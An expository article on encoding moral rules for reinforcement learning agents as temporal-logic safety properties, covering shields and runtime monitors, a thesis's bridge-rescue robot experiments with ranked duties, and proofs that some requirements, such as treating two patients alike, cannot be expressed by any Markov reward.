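# Specifying moral behaviour as a safety property for reinforcement learning agents

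## Sequential agents, norms and safety properties

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise the reward it collects over time. The agent may be a robot, a game character or a program that operates other programs. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so an action's merit, including its moral merit, may become clear only many steps later. Opening a door is usually harmless, but it is wrong if the agent promised an hour ago to leave it shut. To state rules about whole courses of action, researchers have borrowed from program verification, where engineers since the 1970s have written requirements on sequences of states and checked programs against them. A designer who takes this approach writes a moral rule as a safety property, which is a requirement whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and remains a violation whatever happens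 next.

As an introductory example, a household robot cleans a flat and earns reward for clean rooms. Its owner has told it never to enter a room while someone is asleep there. The bedroom is dirty, and someone is asleep in it.

### States, rewards and policies

The usual model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, lists its parts: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, transition probabilities P, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state of the flat records where the robot is, which rooms are dirty, who is asleep and for how much longer. The actions are to move, clean or wait. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward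 the robot receives for that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything that affects the future.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one picks with fixed probabilities. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions it passes through, and collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on along the way. Their discounted return is

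r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the robot is in the hall and the sleeper will wake in three steps. Entering the bedroom takes one step and gives no reward, and cleaning it takes one more step and gives a reward of 10. If the robot goes straight in, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it waits three steps first, the 10 is the fifth reward and the return is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. A robot that maximises return will therefore enter while the person is still asleep.

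The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Under the best policy for the flat as described so far, entering has a Q-value of 9 and waiting one step has a Q-value of 8.1, because the robot would then enter one step later. An agent that knew these values could choose the action with the highest one without planning ahead. In practice, the agent estimates them. In Q-learning, a common method, it updates its estimate after every step, moving it part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state. Suppose each update moves the estimate halfway to this target and all estimates start at zero. The first time the robot cleans the bedroom, the estimate for "clean" rises to 5. The next time it enters, the estimate for "enter" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The reward for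 cleaning thus raises the estimates for earlier actions in the trajectory, without the robot needing to know P.

A penalty for entering while someone sleeps can fix this if it is large enough. With a penalty of 5 points, going straight in returns 4, less than the 6.56 for waiting. But if the sleeper has ten more steps to go, waiting returns only about 3.14, and the robot walks in again. In this flat any penalty of 9 or more is enough, since waiting never returns less than zero, but an owner who then doubles the reward for a clean bedroom has to recalculate the penalty. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni argue in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in a large environment with many rules, setting a penalty for each bad event is tedious, if it is possible at all, and nobody can work out the rules from the numbers.

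### Labels and norms

The robot's state consists of coordinates and sensor readings, but the owner's rule mentions neither, so labels are used to connect the two. A label is a statement that is true or false in each state, and a labelling function assigns to each state the set of labels true there. An MDP with such a function is a labelled MDP. The flat example starts with two labels: "inside" (the robot is in the bedroom) and "asleep" (someone is sleeping there). While the robot is in the hall and the person is sleeping, only "asleep" is true. If the robot goes in at once, both are true. If it waits for the sleeper to wake, only "inside" is true when it enters. Dargasz likewise uses labels to represent the morally relevant facts of a situation.

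The rule can now refer to facts in the world, but it depends on accurate labels. If the camera misses a child under a blanket, "asleep" stays false, and every later check passes while the robot vacuums beside the bed. Labels also describe states, not actions, so a rule about knocking needs a label such as "knocked" that becomes true in the state after the knock.

A norm obliges, forbids or permits something. Deontic logic is the formal logic of these notions, and its traditional scheme, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), defines the others in terms of obligation. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, and optional if neither it nor its opposite is obligatory. The scheme closely resembles the logic of necessity, in which whatever is necessary is true. Obligations, however, can be violated,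 so a formalism for norms has to be able to represent violations.

Most everyday norms are conditional. Neufeld and colleagues write O(p|q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory", so the owner's rule becomes O(¬inside | asleep), where ¬ means "not". A state violates O(p|q) if q is true and p is false in that state, and a trajectory complies if it contains no such state.

A permission can be weak or strong. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. A strong permission is an explicit exception to one, as when the owner adds that the robot may go in if the smoke alarm sounds. An agent cannot violate a permission; the exception only suspends the prohibition. If the formal language cannot suspend a rule, the designer can write the exception into the rule's condition, as in O(¬inside | asleep and no alarm). Norm systems also contain definitions of the form "X counts as Y", such as "dozing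 on the sofa counts as sleeping". Some obligations, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once the agent has violated another obligation. For example, if the robot is in the room with a sleeper, it must leave at once.

### Rules as formulas about trajectories

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about trajectories. It adds operators for time to the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then). In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2024) credits Amir Pnueli with bringing temporal logic into computer science in 1977.

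| Formula | Name | True at a point in a trajectory when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds in the next state |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or in some later state |
| G p | always | p holds now and in every later state |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |

F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F¬p, which means "p is never false".

The owner's rule translates as G(asleep → ¬inside), which means that in every state, if someone is asleep, the robot is not in the room. This follows the general recipe of Neufeld and colleagues, who translate O(p|q) as G(q → p). The formula does not quite match the owner's word, "enter". If the robot is already cleaning the room when someone lies down and dozes off, the trajectory violates the formula even though the robot did not enter while anyone was asleep. Only the owner can say whether this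 should count as a violation. If it should not, G((asleep ∧ ¬inside) → X ¬inside), where ∧ means "and", forbids only entering. It requires that whenever someone is asleep and the robot is outside, the robot is still outside one step later.

A second household rule, "do not go in before you have knocked", can be written as (¬inside U knocked) ∨ G ¬inside, where ∨ means "or". The robot must either stay out until it has knocked or stay out for good. Logicians call this combination "weak until". The second option is needed because U ("until") requires the knock to happen eventually, so under ¬inside U knocked alone, a robot that never goes near the bedroom and never knocks would break the rule.

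The third rule is "if the smoke alarm sounds, alert the household", or G(alarm → F alert).

People often get such translations wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between English and LTL. In both 2021 and 2022, students who had taken a course on the subject got 47% of their translations into LTL wrong. Researchers with some experience of LTL, most of them from formal methods, got 28% wrong, though there were only 29 of them and each answered just two such questions. Error rates for reading formulas were lower, between 15% and 24%. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without it, the owner's rule becomes asleep → ¬inside, which constrains only the first state, so a robot that starts in the hall satisfies it whatever it does next. Greenman and colleagues also found the same ambiguity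 as in "enter". Some people read "the blue light will turn on" as a change from off to on, when it was meant to say only that the light would be on.

Translating requirements into temporal logic remains difficult when a language model does it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorts the errors in a set of failed machine translations. The largest group, with 32 errors, contains formulas that omit part of the requirement. Another 23 are formulas that can be true even when the requirement is violated. These are the most worrying errors for a moral rule, because a checker that relies on such a formula would accept the misconduct.

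### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the requirements on a program into two kinds. A safety property requires that something never happens, such as the program stopping with a wrong answer. A liveness property requires that something does happen, such as the program stopping. Earlier work on correctness had dealt with these two examples, and Lamport generalised them because most programs made of several interacting processes are not supposed to stop.

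Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction the form that later work uses. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, namely those that meet the requirement, and they extend a trajectory that ends by repeating its last state for ever. P is a safety property if every trajectory σ outside P has some first stretch, say its first i states, that no continuation can bring back into P:

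for every σ not in P, there is an i such that for every infinite β, σᵢβ is not in P.

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ is that stretch followed by β. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, use the standard name for such a stretch, a bad prefix. P is a liveness property if there are no bad prefixes at all:

for every finite α, there is an infinite β such that αβ is in P.

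In practice, applying the definitions to a rule means checking whether a finite stretch of behaviour can break it permanently.

The rule "never be in the bedroom while someone sleeps there" is a safety property because any trajectory that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, at the first state where "inside" and "asleep" are both true. The robot can then back out and apologise, but nothing it does removes that state from the trajectory.

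"Do not go in before you have knocked" is also a safety property when written with the weak until operator. The bad prefix ends at the first state where the robot is inside without having knocked. An observer who saw only that state could not detect the violation, because it also depends on whether the robot knocked earlier.

The rule "If the alarm sounds, alert the household eventually" is a liveness property rather than a safety property. However long the robot has ignored the alarm, it might still raise the alert at the next step, so no finite stretch of behaviour can show that it has broken the rule.

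With a deadline, the rule becomes "alert the household within two steps of the alarm", or G(alarm → (alert ∨ X alert ∨ XX alert)). This is a safety property, because if there has been no alert two steps after the alarm, the rule is permanently broken. Zhu and colleagues concentrate on safety because one often needs to know by when something good will happen, not just that it will. Treating rules that count steps as safety properties depends on using Alpern and Schneider's definition. Lamport's own formal definition, from 1984, assumed that repeating a state never affects whether a property holds, and a deadline in steps violates that assumption.

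A yes to the question does not quite prove that a rule is a safety property, because every violation of the rule must show up in a finite stretch of behaviour. The first attempt at the knocking rule, ¬inside U knocked, does not meet this condition. A robot can break it by entering without knocking, which shows up in a finite stretch, or by staying out and never knocking, which does not. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that combines safety and liveness but is neither on its own. Here the safety part is "no entry before a knock", and the liveness part is "a knock eventually".

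They prove that every property splits this way. For any property P, the safety part contains all trajectories with no bad prefix for P, and the liveness part contains all trajectories in P plus all those with a bad prefix. Only the trajectories in P belong to both parts. The liveness part is a liveness property because any finite stretch either can continue into P or is itself a bad prefix, and in both cases some continuation lies in that part. So whatever a designer requires of a trajectory, one component of the requirement is to avoid bad prefixes, though for a pure liveness property that component rules nothing out.

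Two features of the definitions can mislead a designer. First, the continuation β ranges over all sequences of states, including ones the robot could never bring about. If its battery dies just after the alarm, the robot will never alert anyone, but the rule without a deadline still has no bad prefix, because some continuation includes an alert. Second, the same rule can be a safety property in training and a liveness property in deployment. Dargasz notes that agents usually train on episodes of finite length and may then work without interruption once deployed. In an episode of 200 steps, "eventually" means "by step 200", so the rule has a deadline and is a safety property. It becomes a liveness property when the robot works in the flat with no set end.

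Zhu and colleagues identify safety properties in LTL by the form of the formula. Negation signs may stand only directly in front of labels, and U may not occur, which also rules out F because F abbreviates a U. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) excludes both operators by name. The restriction on negation is needed because ¬G¬alert contains neither F nor U but means exactly "F alert", which is a liveness property. In the literature on moral agents, Neufeld and colleagues describe the safety fragment of LTL as the formulas without U, built from X, G and F. This description is too loose because it admits "F alert".

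Every formula that meets this condition expresses a safety property. Zhu and colleagues conjectured the converse, that every safety property expressible in LTL has a formula of this kind, and *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) reports this as an established result. For example, the version of the knocking rule above contains a U, but an equivalent formula does not. The wrong recipe does not affect the formulas that Neufeld and colleagues later use, which contain only G and X.

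Safety properties are attractive largely because a simple program can detect violations by reading the states one by one and raising an alarm at the end of the first bad prefix. Lamport points out that any safety property becomes a condition on single states once one adds enough variables. The knocking rule needs only one extra variable, which records whether the robot has ever knocked, and the check becomes "if inside, has knocked". The robot's own state should also include this variable, because its policy can take account of the knock only if the state records it.

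However, an alarm raised after a violation comes too late for the sleeper. A shield prevents violations by checking each action before the robot takes it and blocking or replacing dangerous ones. It has to look ahead, because the robot may reach a state that breaks no rule yet but where it can no longer avoid breaking one. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a game between a controller and its environment, which the controller wins by never completing a bad prefix. Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, but the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

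### What the designer asserts

Treating moral behaviour as a safety property means that the designer specifies which trajectories are forbidden, each recognisable at some definite step, and leaves the agent free to maximise reward among the rest. In the flat, this rules out the trajectory worth 9, and the best remaining one is worth 6.56. If the sleeper needs ten more steps, the robot waits ten steps for a return of 3.14, and it would still wait if the reward for a clean bedroom were larger. A penalty ensures this only if its size is right. A constrained MDP does not ensure it either, because it caps the expected total cost of violations and so may allow an occasional one.

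How much freedom the robot has depends on how the rule is worded. Under G(asleep → ¬inside), if the residents may fall asleep at any moment, the only policy certain to comply is never to enter the bedroom. Under the version that forbids crossing the threshold while someone is asleep, the robot can clean there as long as everyone is awake when it enters. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the trajectories it permits. A robot that runs its vacuum cleaner against the bedroom door complies as fully as one that cleans the kitchen instead, so an owner who cares about the difference has to write another rule.

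## Duties to avoid harm and duties to rescue in a bridge-crossing robot

For a 2025 master's thesis, Dargasz simulated a delivery robot on a grid of squares. The robot has to carry a package from the northern shore of a river to the southern one, over a narrow bridge that people also use. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the water. Other people fall in by accident. Anyone who falls in eventually drowns unless the robot pulls them out. The simulation follows a design that *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) had described but not tested.

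At each step the robot moves one square, stays where it is, or pulls someone out of a neighbouring water square. The labels B ("a person is on the bridge") and D ("a person is in the water") mark the morally relevant facts. Unlike the household robot, which could obey its owner's main rule by staying out of the bedroom, this robot lets people drown if it only keeps out of everyone's way.

### What a check on single moves misses

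Suppose a designer inspects each move on its own and asks whether it pushed anyone and whether anyone drowned during it.

Suppose two people are in the water, one to the east and one to the west. The program that evaluates the robot in Dargasz's experiments requires it to rescue whoever fell in first. The robot's standard input lists only positions, so it cannot determine whom to rescue first. The designer has to expand the state to include the order in which people fell in.

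Suppose one person is in the water and will drown in six steps, which is exactly how long the robot needs to reach them and pull them out. The robot instead spends one step moving away, towards its delivery point. This passes the check because the robot pushes nobody and nobody drowns during that step. But the robot now needs seven steps and has five, so every trajectory from here includes a drowning. The check doesn't fail until the person drowns, five steps after the mistake.

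In some versions of the grid, people cannot drown and stay in the water until the robot pulls them out. Leaving someone in a cold river for one more step does little harm, so a robot that considers each step separately never rescues them. The harm is serious only in total, so a safety check has to add it up across steps.

### Which duties are safety properties

| Duty | As a rule about trajectories | Kind |
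|---|---|---|
| Push no one off the bridge | G ¬pushed | safety |
| Rescue people before they drown | G ¬drowned | safety |
| Rescue people eventually | G(in water → F out of water) | liveness |
| Rescue people within 20 steps | no one is in the water for more than 20 steps in a row | safety |
| Rescue people as fast as possible | none | optimisation |

The robot violates its duty to avoid harm at the step when it pushes someone. Its duty to rescue someone before they drown also has a definite point of failure, which is the step when the person drowns.

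If people in the water cannot drown, there is no moment at which the robot has definitively failed to rescue them, so "rescue eventually" is a liveness property, like the household rule about the smoke alarm. Dargasz points out that the usual constrained MDP cannot express this duty, since no finite sequence of states violates it. A deadline also makes violations detectable here. With a limit of 20 steps, the bad prefix ends at the person's 21st step in the water. Setting the limit adds a moral choice that the original duty did not contain, because a robot that arrives one step late violates the rule, while one that needlessly delays until the last step satisfies it.

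The wording Dargasz uses in the experiments, "as fast as possible", fits neither category. Whether a rescue was as fast as possible depends on which other trajectories the robot could have taken, so an observer who sees only the actual trajectory cannot judge this without a model of the river.

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it only observes a program as it runs and halts it before a forbidden step. The monitor must base each decision on the finitely many steps so far, with no information about later ones. It cannot allow an unacceptable sequence of steps on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any requirement that such a monitor can enforce is therefore a safety property.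 In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, since the seller may do nothing.

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The time limit turns a liveness property into a safety property, just as the 20-step limit does on the river. Halting the program cannot enforce this rule, because the seconds keep passing while the user waits. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, halting works, because the steps stop too.

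A monitor that can only watch and halt the robot can stop it from walking into someone and pushing them, but halting a robot that is walking away from a drowning swimmer does not save the swimmer. "No one drowns" is therefore a safety property that such a monitor cannot enforce. Dargasz makes the same distinction in different terms. Without the robot, there would be no pushes by it, but people would still drown, so the robot must refrain to fulfil one duty and intervene to fulfil the other. This also matches a disputed distinction in moral philosophy between doing harm and allowing it. To enforce the duty to intervene, a shield would need a model of the river and the ability to send the robot to the swimmer in time.

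### How the robot chooses a move

The robot's moral reasoning follows a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. Its rules are default rules, which lead from a fact to a duty and hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. The robot starts with none and should end up with two:

- δ₁: if a person is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- δ₂: if a person is in the water, rescue them as fast as possible.

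Suppose the robot has learned a duty to avoid harm and a duty to rescue, but no ranking between them. It stands at the northern end of the bridge with a person directly in front of it, and someone else is in the water on the far side.

The robot first reads the labels. B and D are both true, so both rules apply. It then works out which moves comply with each duty. The duty not to push anyone rules out only the move down onto the bridge. The duty to rescue as fast as possible allows only the move that a separately trained rescue policy selects, which here is that same move down. No move complies with both duties, so the robot records them as conflicting.

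The robot then looks for a set of rules it can follow together. Every rule in the set must apply, none may contradict another, and no higher-ranked rule that applies may override any of them. Without a ranking, the set containing only δ₁ and the set containing only δ₂ both qualify, and the robot picks one at random.

If the robot's choice includes a task such as a rescue, the policy for that task chooses the move. If it includes only constraints, a shield blocks the forbidden moves and the delivery policy chooses among the rest. A robot that has picked δ₁ may therefore walk left towards its delivery point, because the duty to rescue no longer influences that step. The robot repeats the whole procedure at the next step.

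A "moral judge" corrects mistakes by naming the duty the robot should have followed and the fact that supports it. In this example the correction is "rescue, because a person is in the water". The robot adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't already have it and ranks it above every rule it has just followed, so next time it will rescue. Dargasz intends the judge to be a person or a group, but in the experiments it is a program with fixed rules. The published update procedure only adds rankings, so two judges who disagreed about the bridge would leave the robot with each rule ranked above the other.

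Baum and colleagues sent all duties through one shield and assumed that the designer would supply the moves that comply with each duty. Dargasz added a separate rescue policy, which the robot learns by reinforcement learning. A later paper, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), presents a design that also separates moral reasoning from the choice of actions and relies on an outside adviser who gives corrections with reasons.

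Dargasz trained three neural networks, one each for deliveries, rescues and guarding the bridge. The rescue network receives a reward only when the last person is out of the water. Dargasz had considered rewarding each rescue, but that would probably have taught the robot to push people into the water in order to rescue them.

The guard network is trained as an adversary to find the move most likely to push someone off the bridge. The shield blocks any move that the guard scores above 0.8. Dargasz lists the states on the main test map in which a move exceeded this threshold. All of those moves were steps into an occupied bridge square, with scores from 0.81 to about 1, while the other moves in those states scored below 0.07. The guard scores only the next step, so the robot may still walk right up to someone on the bridge. If a collision pushed people off only half the time, a guard trained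 under those conditions would score it at about 0.5, below the threshold, and the shield would allow every collision.

### What happened in the tests

The main test used a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the southern shore and always fell in at the same spot. Anyone the robot collided with was pushed into the water, and anyone in the water drowned after 15 steps, on a timer the robot could not observe. Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each and the guard on 30,000 single steps. The judge then corrected the robot's reasoning for 100 episodes, teaching it that rescuing people outranks not pushing them.

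For comparison, Dargasz used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to train a single network for 30,000 episodes on a combined reward. This reward adds the points for delivery to a moral reward, which is positive for rescues and negative for pushes. The moral reward is weighted heavily enough that the best policy overall is also the best one morally.

Each result in the table comes from 1,000 test episodes. The last column gives the number of rescues out of the episodes in which someone was in the water. The later rows come from maps with two bridges, where Dargasz changed one detail and tested both robots without retraining them.

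| Change after training | Robot | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ranked rules | 1,000 | 44 | 631 of 631 |
| None | Moral reward | 1,000 | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| People fall in at another spot | Ranked rules | 1,000 | 0 | 99 of 396 |
| People fall in at another spot | Moral reward | 1,000 | 7 | 61 of 791 |
| A bystander blocks the other bridge | Ranked rules | 1,000 | 438 | – |
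| A bystander blocks the other bridge | Moral reward | 477 | 195 | – |

On the unchanged map, the robot with ranked rules did what the judge had taught it. It detected 44 conflicts and pushed 44 people, and it rescued everyone in the water. It had fewer people to rescue than the other robot because it often delivered its package before the person on the shore reached the dangerous spot.

The robot trained on moral reward did better on these measures. It had learned that there was time to wait for the bridge to clear, although it could not observe the timer either. It had also learned where the person would fall in, and it waited there. Dargasz regards both behaviours as overfitting, since the timer and the spot are peculiar to one map. That seems right about the spot, but we would want a rescuer to wait for a bystander to move when there is time, so the objection to that behaviour can only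 be that the robot learned it from a fixed timer.

Both robots did badly on the harder test of changed maps. When the dangerous spot was moved, the rescue network kept heading for its old location. When the bystander stood on the other bridge, the robot with ranked rules pushed people off in large numbers and detected no conflict, because its guard had never seen anyone there. Its rules were unchanged and still correct, but they had no effect on a danger the guard failed to recognise.

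Dargasz argues for separate networks because less of the robot needs retraining when its environment changes. After the spot moved, a new rescue network was enough to make the robot reliable again, while the other robot needed a new weight and had to relearn everything. The blocked bridge required more retraining. With only the guard retrained, the robot pushed nobody but delivered just 586 packages, because the delivery network kept trying the bridge that the shield had closed. Dargasz had to retrain that network with the shield switched on. In another test, a robot that had learned its route without a shield delivered no packages in 1,000 episodes once the shield was active, but delivered all 1,000 after training with it.

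The ranked rules also worked on a larger map, nine squares by nine, with three bridges and four people. The robot made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes with someone in the water. It pushed people 40 times, again only when it had detected a conflict. Dargasz could not train the other robot on this map because calculating its weight took longer than a two-hour limit.

Dargasz also made the river unpredictable and started the robot 1,000 times in the dilemma, with a bystander in its way and a swimmer in the water. A collision now pushed the bystander off the bridge half the time. When a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people off. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450 people off. The robot always went straight for the swimmer. Dargasz counts this consistency partly in its favour, since a robot trained on reward might suddenly change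 its behaviour when the risk of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a difference with no moral importance.

### When a rescue endangers a bystander

Some researchers treat moral behaviour in reinforcement learning as a matter of obeying constraints. Dargasz objects that morality may well require a bridge-crossing robot to try to rescue a swimmer even if it might knock a bystander into the river. Few people would call that safe, so ethics may require more than safety.

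A robot that knocks people off bridges is not safe in the everyday sense, even if it does so for a good reason. In the formal sense, "push no one" and "let no one drown" are both safety properties, and so is the requirement to satisfy both. But from some states, no trajectory satisfies both. If the designer writes the two duties as constraints in a constrained MDP and sets both limits to zero, the robot may have no permissible action.

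Ranking the duties resolves this deadlock. A designer can write the ranking into the rule itself, as in "push no one, unless someone would otherwise drown". This rule is also a safety property, because a push without an emergency violates it at the moment it happens. But the robot then needs an accurate label for emergencies, and the rule no longer protects every bystander.

The experiments suggest that a ranking alone is not enough. On the main map the robot had time to wait for the bystander and still reach the swimmer, so the 44 pushes were unnecessary. The conflict arose only because the duty said "as fast as possible", which made even one step of waiting a violation. Dargasz proposes splitting the duty in two and ranking the results as follows:

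1. Rescue people before they drown.
2. Push no one.
3. Rescue people as fast as possible.

If there is time, a robot with this ranking waits for the bridge to clear and then hurries. It also helps people who are stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, whom the first duty alone would not cover. Dargasz did not test this version, which would require the robot to estimate how long the swimmer can hold out. The robot could not observe this in the experiments.

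A fixed ranking also doesn't account for probabilities. Suppose the bystander in the unpredictable river scenario moves on after one step. At a 10% risk of drowning per step, waiting would have lost about 76 of the 761 rescues and avoided most or all of the 456 pushes. At 30%, it would have lost about 124 of 413 rescues. Saving those extra people may still justify the pushes, but the robot never compares the two. It also doesn't count people, since B is true whether one person or five are on the bridge.

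Dargasz suggests making the ranking depend on expected outcomes. If some safe move still leaves the rescue with an expected value above a threshold, the duty not to push comes first. Otherwise, the duty to rescue does. Dargasz wants the judge, not the programmer, to set the threshold. The proposed rule also checks only whether waiting is good enough, not whether rushing is any better. If the swimmer is almost certain to drown either way, waiting fails the test and the robot pushes the bystander, even though this barely improves the swimmer's chances.

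Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would probably rank the duty not to push above the duty to rescue. Dargasz defends putting rescue first because the judge doesn't know how long the swimmer can stay afloat or whether a collision would push the bystander off. This argument is not strong, because for all the judge knows, the swimmer has plenty of time and the bystander is certain to fall. A better reason might be that the robot can pull the bystander out afterwards, as it did on the main map. The architecture works equally well with either order, so the fact that the robot follows its ranking is not evidence that the ranking is correct.

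Both robots also ranked every moral duty above the delivery, which looks excessive in one test. Someone is stuck in the water but cannot drown, and the robot can reach them by a short route or by a slightly longer one that passes the delivery point. Both robots took the short route, but Dargasz thinks the longer one could be morally acceptable because the robot's job is to deliver packages. A duty to rescue "within 20 steps" would allow the detour if the robot still arrived in time.

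## Why no step-by-step reward can demand equal treatment of two patients

One of the two robots on the bridge learned its duties from a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many duties can be taught this way, but some moral requirements cannot be written as a Markov reward, as a small example shows.

### Two patients, two treatments

A medical agent meets either patient 1 or patient 2, each with probability ½. The two are alike in every medically relevant respect. The agent gives treatment A or treatment B, and the episode ends. The designer doesn't mind which treatment the agent uses, as long as it would treat both patients alike.

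There are four deterministic policies. AB, for example, means "A for patient 1, B for patient 2". AA and BB are acceptable, while AB and BA are not. If R(1, A) is the reward for giving A to patient 1, and so on, the expected returns are:

- V(AA) = ½R(1, A) + ½R(2, A)
- V(BB) = ½R(1, B) + ½R(2, B)
- V(AB) = ½R(1, A) + ½R(2, B)
- V(BA) = ½R(1, B) + ½R(2, A)

The first two lines together contain each of the four rewards once, and so do the last two. Therefore

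V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way. Changing the probabilities doesn't help. If patient 1 turns up 90% of the time, 0.9 and 0.1 replace the halves and the two sums still match.

The designer can make one acceptable policy the best. A reward of 1 for giving either patient treatment A gives AA a value of 1, AB and BA a value of ½, and BB a value of 0. The agent then treats both patients alike, but BB, which also treats them alike, ranks below the two policies that discriminate. If the designer makes AA and BB tie for best, all four policies tie.

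Settling for AA may be good enough if nothing else depends on the choice of treatment. But suppose the agent also earns money for the hospital, and the patients' insurers pay different rates. Treatment A brings in 3 for patient 1 and nothing for patient 2, while B brings in 2 for either. The agent will choose AB, which earns 2.5 on average per patient, although the best acceptable policy is BB, which earns 2. Deducting 1.5 whenever patient 1 gets A makes the agent choose BB. If patient 2's insurer then starts paying 4 for A, the best acceptable policy becomes AA, but the old deduction makes the agent choose BA, which again treats the patients unequally. To set the right deduction, the designer must first work out the best acceptable policy, which the agent was supposed to find.

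### Which tasks a reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this limitation in general. Their main example is the two-patient problem with the actions renamed in one state, so that the agent has to take each of two actions exactly once. They distinguish three things a designer might mean by a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have a higher value than every other policy. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for best.
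- **An ordering of policies.** The designer may rank some policies as excellent, others as tolerable and others as terrible, and the values must follow that ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** Here the discounted returns of the trajectories must follow the ranking.

For each kind, they prove that some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. The two-patient example illustrates all three kinds. Ranking AA and BB above AB and BA is an ordering of policies. For an ordering of trajectories, suppose the agent treats patient 1 and then patient 2 in the same episode. Giving both patients A then yields a return of R(1, A) + γR(2, A), and the same cancellation occurs.

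The proofs by Abel and colleagues also contain a more general reason. In an MDP, one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If every acceptable policy is better than every unacceptable one, a sequence of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set. Single-state changes must therefore connect the acceptable policies. AA and BB are not connected in this way, since changing one patient's treatment leads to AB or BA. They give the example of a grid in which the agent must "always move the same direction", where each of the four acceptable policies differs from the others in every square. Rules that demand consistency without saying which consistent policy to adopt often have acceptable policies that are disconnected like this.

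The retrospective *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result too strongly, as if every finite environment contained a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. In an environment with one state and two actions, every such set has a suitable reward.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a reward whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

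1. List the acceptable policies and their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state.
2. For each listed policy, compute how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and each neighbour's value to be lower by at least ε.
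4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, output them. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

In the two-patient example, the neighbouring policies are AB and BA. If both acceptable policies have value v, the values of AB and BA add up to 2v, so they can't both be below v. The largest possible ε is therefore zero, and the algorithm reports failure.

Step 4 is a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in its size. However, the designer must know the transition probabilities and list the acceptable policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues show that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

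The experiments used 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less similar, as the argument about connected policies would suggest. These figures don't measure how many moral rules are inexpressible, because designers don't pick rules at random.

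They also tested a reward designed by the algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies kept well clear of the fire. Over 50 runs, agents trained on this reward quickly learned one of those policies. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, came close but did not fully match either.

### Several objectives, risk and what might have happened

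Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. But they want a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. For instance, if treatment A earns a reward of 1, an agent that has only discovered BB and AB will prefer AB, even though AB treats the two patients differently.

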